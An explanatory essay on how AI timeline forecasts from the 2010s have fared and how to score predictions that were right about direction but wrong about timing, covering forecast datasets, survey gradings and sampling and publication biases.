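# AI Timeline Predictions of the 2010s: Their Track Record, and How to Score Forecasts That Had the Right Direction but the Wrong Speed

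## What was predicted in the 2010s and why scoring it is hard

An AI timeline prediction is a statement about when artificial intelligence will reach some ability, such as winning at a board game or doing every job that people do. In the 2010s, researchers answered surveys, public figures gave dates in interviews, and futurists extrapolated dates from trends in computing power. The survey paper *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts, a research project that collects such predictions, had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI alone. Enough time has passed to check some predictions from that decade, but scoring them is awkward. Someone who predicted in 2016 that machines would first write passable essays in 2035 was right that they would do it but wrong about when, and there is no obvious rule for scoring such a prediction.

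Whether forecasters in the 2010s generally underestimated the speed of AI progress still needs to be tested, even though the usual view is that AI advances faster than forecasters expect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade", but one of its examples is a forecast from 2021. Forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, and it reached 67.5%. They did underestimate the speed of progress, but in the 2020s. For a 2016 survey of AI researchers, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly.

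### What AI could do, from 2010 to late 2026

In 2010 no program could reliably name the object in a photograph. That year researchers started an annual contest, the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and had five guesses at each. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that the winner got 28.2% of them wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut the error to 16.4% with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples which visual features matter. The next-best team had an error of 26.2%. In 2013 the vast majority of entrants used the same kind of network, and the winning error fell to 11.7%, then to 6.7% in 2014.

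The reported human error on this test is 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) presented a program with 4.94% error, but warned that beating people on this dataset did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. People made mistakes on tasks such as telling apart 120 kinds of dog, while the program still failed on pictures that people find easy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the first win over people to a different program, ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with 3.57% error. Sources therefore disagree about which program first beat people, even though the test has a single error measure and a public contest.

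The next advance came in Go, a board game that computers had long failed to master. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It had learned from the games of human experts and from millions of games against itself, as Science News reported in *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called the result "a decade earlier than many predicted". Hassabis, who ran the company that built AlphaGo, didn't say who had made those predictions. People repeat remarks like this for years, but nobody can score them without knowing who predicted what, and when.

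The breakthrough in language came last, in 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a neural network trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could stay on topic for about a page. On familiar topics it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, while people score more than 92%. Forecasters in 2016 had seen the breakthroughs in images and Go but nothing like GPT-2, and forecasters in 2011 had seen none of the three.

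By late 2026, AI systems are doing much harder tasks. In November, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. But the best model scored only 12% on a test of high-value work, from chip design to law, that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) described in *GDPx* on 2 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who evaluate models at the research organisation METR, wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

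### What people predicted

The most common target was human-level AI, under various names, and it is also the hardest to score. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) points out that no metric exists for progress towards it, whereas chess had a widely accepted measure of performance that gave forecasters something definite to predict. The forecasts also come from a narrow sample of people. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in its collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–2012.

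Dates for narrow milestones are easier to score. It is clear whether a program has beaten the best Go player, for example, though ImageNet shows that the wording can still matter. The 2016 survey that Levermore graded contains a list of such dates, which are the decade's best material for testing forecasts.

Predictions about jobs and products depend on whether people adopt a system as well as whether it works. In early 2017 Toby Walsh asked 849 people, some of them AI and robotics experts and most of them readers of a news site, which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, according to the wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines*. That deadline is 2037, and even then, an occupation that was never automated may still have been "at risk". Unexpected events in business and politics can also make predictions fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes about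 ten predictions a year and grades them the year after. With half credit for partial successes, its predictions scored 75% on industry but 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The last two figures are based on only four predictions each, so they are weak evidence.

Other predictions came from extending curves. Hans Moravec in 1988 and Ray Kurzweil in 2001 had extended the growth of computing power per dollar until it matched estimates for the human brain, and forecasters kept extending trends this way through the 2010s. Somebody has to choose the shape of the curve, so the method also relies on judgment, even if it feels more objective than asking people for their hunches. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2011 could have extended the two ImageNet results then available, error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. A straight line through them drops 2.4 points a year and reaches the human level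 of 5.1% around 2020. A curve that loses the same fraction each year, about 8.5%, gets there around 2029. The real date was early 2015. Both extrapolations have the right direction but are too slow, and they differ by nine years even though they use the same two data points.

Some curves also influence the outcomes they are used to predict. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, became a planning target for the chip industry. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecaster who relied on Moore's law may deserve credit for understanding an industry's plans, which is a different skill from foreseeing what researchers will discover.

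### A forecast as a spread of dates

Most quoted predictions are single years, and a single year hides most of what the forecaster thought. The fuller answer is a probability for every date. Let $T$ be the date on which the event happens. The forecast is then a curve

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

the probability that the event has happened by date $t$. The curve can only rise, and it need not reach 1, because a forecaster may think that the event might never come. The date at which it passes one half is the median, which is usually the year that headlines carry. A yes-or-no question such as "will this happen by the end of 2024?" picks out one point on the curve.

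In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at a conference for the dates by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, the answers were around 2015–2030 for 10%, 2040–2080 for 50% and 2100–2250 for 90%. A respondent who answered 2030, 2050 and 2150 would have given a 10% chance to arrival before 2030, so an arrival in 2029 would surprise them but not refute their forecast. If the same forecast were reported only as "expert says 2050", an arrival in 2029 would make it look 21 years off.

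An invented case shows what a scoring rule has to cope with. In 2016 three forecasters, B, C and N, consider the same task. B expects a machine to do it at some point between the start of 2020 and the start of 2040 and has no view on when in between, so B gives each of the twenty years 5%. C does the same for the twenty years from the start of 2026 to the start of 2046. N says that it will not happen this century. In symbols,

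$$F_B(t) = \frac{t-2020}{20}, \qquad F_C(t) = \frac{t-2026}{20}, \qquad F_N(t) = 0,$$

where the B and C formulas hold inside their own ranges and N's holds until the century ends. At the start of 2025 somebody builds a system that does the task.

B's wide range contains the actual date, though B's median is the start of 2030. C predicted much the same future six years later, but C's range starts one year after the event, so it gave the actual date no chance. N wrongly predicted that the event would not happen in the lifetime of anyone taking part. Most people would rank B first, then C, then N, but a rule based only on whether the date fell inside the stated range gives C and N the same score.

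### Why "pessimistic" is a bad word for this

Writers on AI often call a forecast optimistic if it gives an early date and pessimistic if it gives a late one. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that "optimistic forecasts drive funding" and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment. But the same words also describe whether somebody expects AI to turn out well, and a person can expect AI to arrive early and still think it will be a catastrophe. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel asked about timing and outcome separately in August 2011, when they polled 60 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and that around 85% thought it would benefit humanity.

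A forecast is *too slow* if the event came earlier than predicted, and *too fast* if it came later. Judged by their medians, B was five years too slow and C was eleven years too slow. These labels describe only timing, not whether B or C looked forward to the event.

### Right direction, compared with what?

Almost everyone who made an AI forecast in the 2010s expected machines to become more capable. Compared with a forecast of no change, almost everyone was therefore right about the direction, and the compliment is worth very little. "Directionally right" needs a named reference forecast: the actual date must fall on one side of the reference, and the forecaster must have stood on that same side. Changing the reference can reverse the verdict, as it does for B, C and N (with the medians standing in for the full spreads of B and C):

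| Reference forecast | The event came | B (median 2030) | C (median 2036) | N (not this century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not this century | earlier | right | right | same as the reference |
| Start of 2033 | earlier | right | wrong | wrong |
| Start of 2028 | earlier | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Start of 2022 | later | right | right | right |

The last row is odd because N gets credit despite being wrong about the whole century. If the experts of 2016 had expected AI to do the task by 2022, N was on the correct side of their forecast, since the task took longer than they expected.

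The same thing happens with real events. If Hassabis is right that the common expectation for Go was around 2026, somebody who had said 2021 would have been directionally right against that consensus and still five years too slow. This seems a fair description of a good forecast in a field that was moving faster than its members thought, but it depends on knowing the consensus. The reference point also has to be one that people could have named at the time, because a critic who picks it afterward can make nearly any forecaster look wise or foolish.

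### The week and the fifty years

Suppose a forecaster predicts an event "by the end of 2024" and it happens in the first week of January 2025. Under a strict deadline this is a miss, scored the same as if the event had happened in 2075. But a delay of a few days would hardly matter to anyone who had to plan around the forecast, while a delay of fifty years would ruin their plans.

The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, and its score depends on how partly correct ones are counted. Of the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 that it has graded, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were partials, which had the direction right but failed on a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company behind it. The score is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The choice matters much more for the 2025 forecasts alone, where two hits, five partials and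 three misses give a score of either 20% or 45%. The report tells readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

Many of their outright misses were also errors of timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They defend this harsh scoring, arguing that a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can be wrong about timing.

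Lenient scoring is easy to exploit. A forecast as vague as "AI will change medicine in the coming decades" is almost certain to come true, but it doesn't help a hospital plan. Predicting that nothing will happen also scores well if each year is scored separately. N's view implied "not this year" for every year from 2016 to 2024, and it was correct nine times in a row before the one year that mattered. Lenient scoring can also reward exaggeration. Someone who predicted in 2016 that machines would do all paid work by 2025 got the direction of change right. If that earns half marks, the forecaster loses nothing by naming the most dramatic outcome and the earliest date.

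## Collecting old predictions and making them scorable

The choice of which old predictions to score can settle the result in advance. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy in 2019, noticed that writers defend or dismiss such forecasting by listing a few old forecasts that now look prescient or a few that failed badly.

Selected quotations can make experts seem always too pessimistic or always too optimistic about when a technology will arrive. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on scientists who underestimated the pace of progress, quotes Wilbur Wright's confession that in 1901 he told his brother "man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew two years later. The promises of AI researchers in the 1960s, read alone, would give the opposite impression.

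### From a remark to a record

The remedy is to set the sampling rule before looking at outcomes. The rule could be "every dated statement about machine translation in these two journals from 2010 to 2015", but not "notable predictions", since people often find a prediction notable because of how it turned out.

The collector then writes down who spoke, when, in what exact words, about what event, by what deadline, with what probability and under what conditions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a 1959 forecast by the mathematician I. J. Good that shows why each item matters:

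| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker and date | I. J. Good, 1959 |
| Exact words | "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" |
| Event | "a really useful artificial brain" |
| Deadline | None, but the range works out at 1972 to 1989 |
| Probability | None for the range; better than even that it happens within 100 years |
| Condition | That it does happen within 100 years |

Someone working from memory would probably record this as "Good: AI by 1979" and lose both the range and the condition. Good also revised his forecast. In 1962 he guessed 1978, in 1965 he thought a machine cleverer than any person was more likely than not to be built within the century, and in 1970 he said 1994, give or take ten years. A collection that includes all four forecasts counts Good four times, so the sampling rule has to cover repeat forecasts too.

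Dates and conditions are easy to get wrong even with recent material. When a collector posted *2025 in ai predictions*, one forecaster pointed out that the deadline for their prediction hadn't passed yet. Another reader asked where the collector got the date 2035 for a prediction of a century of progress in a decade. That decade was supposed to begin when transformative AI arrived, so the prediction had no calendar date.

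Many old statements can't be scored. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Muehlhauser's 2019 study, gives the usual reasons: the statement is too vague, the facts needed to check it are hard to find, or the forecaster never put a number on their confidence. The collector should set such statements aside and report how many there were. If 40 out of 400 forecasts are scorable and 30 of those came true, "75% correct" describes only a tenth of the forecasts, and it can't count vague forecasts as wrong.

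### The 95 dated predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter built the best-known collection of AI predictions for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed those 95.

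To make the predictions comparable, Armstrong converted each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer when a source reported a group. If someone predicted only partial AI or only superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to decide whether they meant a range or an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong mentions that one entry is his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he classed as a non-expert's and no longer stands by.

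Predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but many forecasters expected AI after a similar wait. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead (15 to 25 in the abstract), as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

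The finding about experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data contain no column for expertise. They do contain a column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, and one possible entry is "expert authority", which seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. That label has 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each turn up in both groups, so in places the paper compared people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

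| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The predictions from these groups look different, though the samples are tiny, so the paper does not support the claim that experts and laypeople predict the same thing. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last.

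The comparison with failed predictions has another weakness. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the predictions that were still open could not yet be scored. If it arrives in 2030, a forecast of "twenty years" made in 1960 was wrong and the same forecast made in 2010 was right, though the two look identical on a graph of predicted waits. A prediction from 1995 could count as failed in 2012 only if it gave a wait of less than 17 years, so short waits were more likely to end up in the failed group. Still, the resemblance suggests that forecasters' answers changed little over decades of new evidence, which is a fair reason to suspect they weren't using much of it.

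Disagreement between experts is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the outcome. If one expert says 2020 and another says 2070, at least one of them is off by 25 years or more, though the disagreement doesn't show which. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) adds that predictions may still be informative as a set even if most are bad individually.

AI Impacts also cleaned the database, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. They removed duplicates, survey results listed as one person's prediction, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions. This reduced the total from 95 predictions to 65. The median of Armstrong's single years stayed at 2030, so at least that number doesn't depend on the entries they removed.

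### Who predicts, and what gets published

Even a carefully cleaned list of predictions can be a biased sample. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to make a career of it, so the experts consulted about timelines are partly selected for optimism about speed. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats this gap of roughly two decades as about the largest that selection bias could produce between the two groups. It also notes that the gap may instead exist because AGI researchers know more about AGI.

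Publication also biases the record toward early dates, which are usually more newsworthy than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050. Those who expect AI before then will mention it, and the others may have no reason to. Collectors can make this bias worse by leaving out people who reject a prediction. Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but omitted Kapor's. It also listed several predictions of "70 years" from people who had only agreed that AI would come within 70 years, and omitted the people who disagreed.

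Surveys offer a rough check on publication bias, because people answer them even when they have nothing exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar groups, the median survey answer ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later than the public statements. Overall, AI Impacts estimates that publication bias makes median dates less than a decade earlier, and that selecting optimistic groups makes them about two decades earlier.

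AI Impacts measured how far apart the predictions of different groups of forecasters were, and nobody knew the true date, so its result doesn't justify adding twenty or thirty years to every published date. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, the AGI researchers were well informed and everyone else predicted too late a date.

People also remember predictions selectively, depending on how they turned out. Someone who makes ten unrelated forecasts, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has a 65% chance of at least one hit ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), and people will remember the hit. They also remember spectacular failures. A commenter in *Isn’t this article highly susceptible to hindsight bias?* objected that if a group of experts in the 1960s had made very cautious claims, hardly anyone would know about it today. Another replied that conference polls, where this kind of selection matters less, also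 show overconfidence.

### Were the early researchers all too fast?

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources to check the common claim that AI researchers have always promised too much, so today's forecasts should be discounted. He agrees that there was hype, which he says peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But some of the best-known quotations are weaker evidence than they look.

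In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon didn't predict that machines would do everything more cheaply than people, but he did say they would be technically able to do any work people can, and by 1980 they weren't.

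The most dramatic quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as able to explore the moon. A careful collector would list the quotation as disputed and leave it out of Minsky's record.

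A 1972 survey gives a better picture of the field. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. All six pre-1980 public predictions in the database gave waits shorter than the database's median of 30 years, a contrast that AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also points out. So the people who published dates were much bolder than their colleagues. But about 59% of the scientists surveyed also expected human-level systems by 2022, and most people would say such systems hadn't arrived by then.

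The boom of the early 1980s supports the usual story even less. It was mostly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The database contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser also notes that most early AI publications gave no timeline, and that sceptics may have had less motive to write one down. He warns that much of the database came from secondary sources, which often differed from the originals when he checked, and he calls his own review incomplete and unsystematic. His evidence supports a narrower claim, that over about fifteen years a few prominent researchers expected much faster progress than occurred.

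### Sampling a whole archive

One way to avoid favoring famous or memorable predictions is to collect everything people wrote in one place over a fixed period, including the dull parts. Language models have made this cheap. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes downloading all 30 front-page articles, with their comments, for each day of December 2015 from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He sent the 930 threads to the model GPT-5.1 Thinking and asked it to find out what had happened since, name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and give individual users letter grades. The run took around an hour and cost about $58.

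Karpathy's selection of threads is hard to fault because he used a whole month from exactly ten years earlier, regardless of how anything turned out. It includes threads about the announcement of OpenAI and the troubles at Theranos, along with hundreds that are now largely forgotten.

The grading is much weaker. The model chose whom to grade after learning the outcome, so selection by hindsight returned in the choice of comments. A wrong forecast about a forgotten product could easily go ungraded. The instructions also don't define a prediction or request a deadline or a probability. In the user ranking Karpathy published in *Hall of Fame*, the top commenter earned an A+ for being "clear-eyed" about the programming language Go, which sounds more like good technical judgment than a forecast. The instructions don't distinguish bold forecasts from ones everybody shared, and they call for a most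 prescient and a most wrong comment in every thread, even if nobody in it predicted anything. Karpathy reports no comparison with human graders and no second run to check whether the grades are consistent.

Hindsight is a problem for any grader. People who know an outcome overstate how likely it was beforehand. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites this finding from the 1970s, along with a report of similar shifts in language models. Telling a model to pretend it is still 2015 doesn't reliably fix the problem. *HindsightBench* (2026) explains that a model reasoning about a past decision can use what it learned in training about later events, and cites work in which this advantage remained after researchers removed the names.

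A better design would separate finding forecasts from judging outcomes. The model would first list every statement about the future, with its speaker, event and deadline, following a rule that leaves it little discretion. People would then check a random sample of threads, including some where the model found nothing. After that, a separate judge who hasn't seen the forecasts would decide what happened, though even good judges will sometimes disagree.

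### Turning "in about a decade" into probabilities

Most of the records from such an archive would hold a phrase and no probability, and different collectors turn the same phrase into very different dates. AI Impacts point out that Armstrong's midpoint rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead record the earliest date by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. This rule can also mislead, since "AI will obviously exist before 3000" is recorded as the year 3000. The median prediction in the cleaned database is 2037 under the AI Impacts rule and 2030 under Armstrong's.

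A full distribution requires more guesswork. Suppose somebody says at the start of 2014 that a machine will manage a certain task "in about a decade", and gives no further details. It seems fair to put the median at the start of 2024. The spread depends on how the forecaster thinks progress happens. Armstrong and Sotala usefully distinguish AI that comes from "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from AI that needs a new insight.

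If the task needs an insight, it could fall in any year. A constant chance of about 6.7% a year gives a median of ten years. If the task needs grind, a very early success is unlikely, and "about a decade" might mean an 80% chance that the wait is between half and double the stated ten years. With $w$ for the wait in years, the two readings are

$$F_{\text{insight}}(w) = 1 - 2^{-w/10}, \qquad F_{\text{grind}}(w) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(w/10)}{0.541}\right),$$

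where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.541 is the value that leaves 10% below five years and 10% above twenty. The year 2016 runs from $w = 2$ to $w = 3$, so the insight reading gives it $2^{-0.2} - 2^{-0.3}$, or 5.8%. The same subtraction for the grind reading gives 1.2%.

| Reading | During 2016 | By the end of 2016 | By the end of 2023 | After 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight (constant yearly chance) | 5.8% | 18.8% | 50% | 25% |
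| Grind (half to double) | 1.2% | 1.3% | 50% | 10% |

If the event happened in 2016, as AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol did, the forecaster expected it too late on either reading. But the first reading of the same four words gives 2016 five times the probability that the second does.

The width matters even more than the shape. Good allowed himself a factor of one and a half each way. If we use that factor instead of two in the grind reading, and keep the 80%, the chance for 2016 falls to about one in 14,000. Hardly anyone who says "about a decade" in conversation would accept a bet at those odds, so a scorer who used this version would be penalizing the forecaster for confidence they never expressed.

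A forecast that gives only one probability still leaves the scorer to assume the rest of the distribution. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that this "maybe" means a median of around 2070. Assuming a constant yearly chance would put the median around 2060. Scorers should choose a conversion before checking the outcomes, apply it to every forecaster, and repeat the scoring with a second reasonable conversion. If the ranking of forecasters changes, the first ranking depended on the scorer's assumptions.

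## Deciding what happened and when: the 2016 expert survey after ten years

Even when a forecast has dates and probabilities, somebody still has to decide whether and when the event happened. The best example of how hard this is comes from a survey in May and June 2016, in which AI researchers gave written answers to questions about narrow tasks. The most common median answer was ten years, so most of the predictions came due by the middle of 2026.

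### The survey

For their survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The team left the topic out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Half the respondents had been in the field for six years or less.

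The survey covered 32 tasks, from winning at poker to proving new theorems. Each person saw only a random few, so some dates rest on few answers, such as 24 for playing the video game StarCraft and 42 for writing a school essay. Some people gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. The median answers for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances were 2, 4 and 6 years for the video game Angry Birds, and 10, 50 and 90 years for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal.

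Most of the difficulty in scoring the survey comes from its definition of "feasible". A task counted as feasible if a laboratory with top resources could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to. This was a sensible question for researchers, who know more about what is technically possible than about what companies will spend money on. But nobody can observe feasibility directly. A public demonstration proves that a task was feasible, but if there is none, the task may have been impossible or nobody may have tried it.

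### Several dates from one set of answers

Before deciding when an event happened, a scorer needs to know when the researchers expected it. The survey asked this in two ways that should have produced matching forecasts but often didn't. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song answered ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years answered 27.5%.

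Two people graded the survey in 2023 using the median answer among respondents who gave years. I'll call this the raw median only because it involves no curve fitting.

Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves over both versions of the question to get a pooled median. For the school essay, the raw median is 2023 and the pooled median is 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2022 paper, combined the same curves in another way. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, it got late 2033, compared with a raw median of 2026 and a pooled median of 2025. For a bestselling novel, the raw median is 2046, the pooled median is 2049, and the 2022 paper's date is 2059.

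So a scorer can move a prediction by three to thirteen years without changing their judgment of what happened, and that shift is larger than many of the errors they are trying to measure.

### Two gradings in 2023

Patrick Levermore, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that 10 had been achieved, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. To estimate how many the researchers had expected, he gave each task a rough probability based on their answers. These probabilities added up to about 9.

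The totals match well, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The researchers had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by the date that Levermore used, and four of the eight were. The four that weren't were StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Of the other 24 tasks, six had become feasible: writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, answering two kinds of open-ended question, explaining moves in a game, and making a video of a scene from a new angle.

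Later in 2023, the writer Scott Alexander published a second grading, *Through a Glass Darkly*, which gave a year for each task AI had achieved. He counted six predictions that were too early and six that were too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". His best example was the school essay, which the researchers had expected AI to manage in 2023 and which he judged it did that year. Measured by the pooled median of 2026, the forecast was three years too late.

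His count also depends on small choices. The dates in his own table give six forecasts that were too slow, as he says, but seven that were too fast, or eight if half a year counts as an error. Two of these were only a year out, so the difference isn't important in itself, but it shows that "six and six" is less solid than it sounds.

The two gradings agree on 31 of the 32 tasks, differing only on the school essay. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, because each man had read the other's reasoning. Alexander had commented on Levermore's verdicts and withdrew an objection about speech transcription. Levermore changed two verdicts after those comments.

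The 2022 paper had reached quite different results. It counted two tasks, poker and Atari, as achieved by January 2022, while its reading of the 2016 answers implied that 3.92 would be. Poker is the only task counted as achieved in all three gradings. Neither Levermore nor Alexander accepts Atari, and Alexander dates two tasks to 2021 that the paper didn't count, writing Python code and sorting unfamiliar images into groups. The paper said that some language tasks might already be feasible, but that nobody had tested recent models on them.

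Grading in 2023 was also premature, because 15 of the 32 raw medians were exactly ten years, which put their date at 2026. Six of these 15 tasks had already happened by 2023, and these six make up Alexander's list of forecasts that were too slow. The other nine couldn't yet count as too fast, however little progress had been made on them. An even split in 2023 was therefore only an interim result.

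### Feasible or done?

Levermore handled the definition of "feasible" by allowing an extra year. If the researchers expected a task to be feasible by early 2022, he checked whether some program had publicly done it by early 2023. Alexander compared the year of public achievement directly with the median. The choice affects 16 tasks in Alexander's list, those that had either happened or were overdue (leaving out translation, whose median of 2023 had only just arrived):

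| How to date a task that has been done | Too slow | On time | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which a program publicly did it | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| One year earlier, the most the definition allows | 9 | 2 | 5 |

The researchers' forecasts look slightly too fast on Alexander's dating, but too slow if we allow for the year that a laboratory would have needed. The second row fits the survey's definition better, though the true dates probably lie between the two, since not every project takes a full year.

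Even an extra year doesn't help with tasks that nobody tried. Levermore thought his count was probably too low, both for this reason and because laboratories may keep results private. When he was asked how many of the missing tasks top laboratories could have finished by then, he quickly guessed a 40–50% chance that they would have managed two of Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, laundry, and winning at Go with no more practice than a human champion gets.

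Angry Birds is the clearest example. The researchers gave it a 90% chance of being feasible by 2022, and it is the only task that Alexander places outside their 90% range. But it's hard to see why a company with a large budget would spend it on Angry Birds. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that university teams, with much less computing power, have won the annual competition in most years. It also cites the competition's organisers, who suspect that the task is hard because deep learning suits it badly. Either lack of investment or difficulty could explain why the task is still unachieved after a decade, but only difficulty would count against the forecast.

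When Baobao Zhang and her co-authors asked researchers about many of the same tasks in 2019, they replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" to make the answers easier to check. The new wording does that, but it also requires respondents to predict budgets, fashions and company secrecy along with technical progress, so readers can no longer tell from a wrong date which of these they misjudged.

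### Disputed verdicts

The survey counted StarCraft as achieved only if a program, given a video of the screen, could beat the best human players at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached roughly the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019. Levermore first counted the task as done but reversed this two days after publishing, because AlphaStar had beaten one of the world's best players only when that player was under heavy restrictions.

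The case for counting StarCraft as feasible is better than the reversal suggests. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, because a program that wins by clicking faster than any human isn't very interesting, but the survey set no such limit. AlphaStar also got its information from a data feed instead of the screen, which breaks the rule about video, but a well-funded team could plausibly have added a program to read the screen within a year. "Not done" is the right verdict on what happened in public, but the question of feasibility could go either way.

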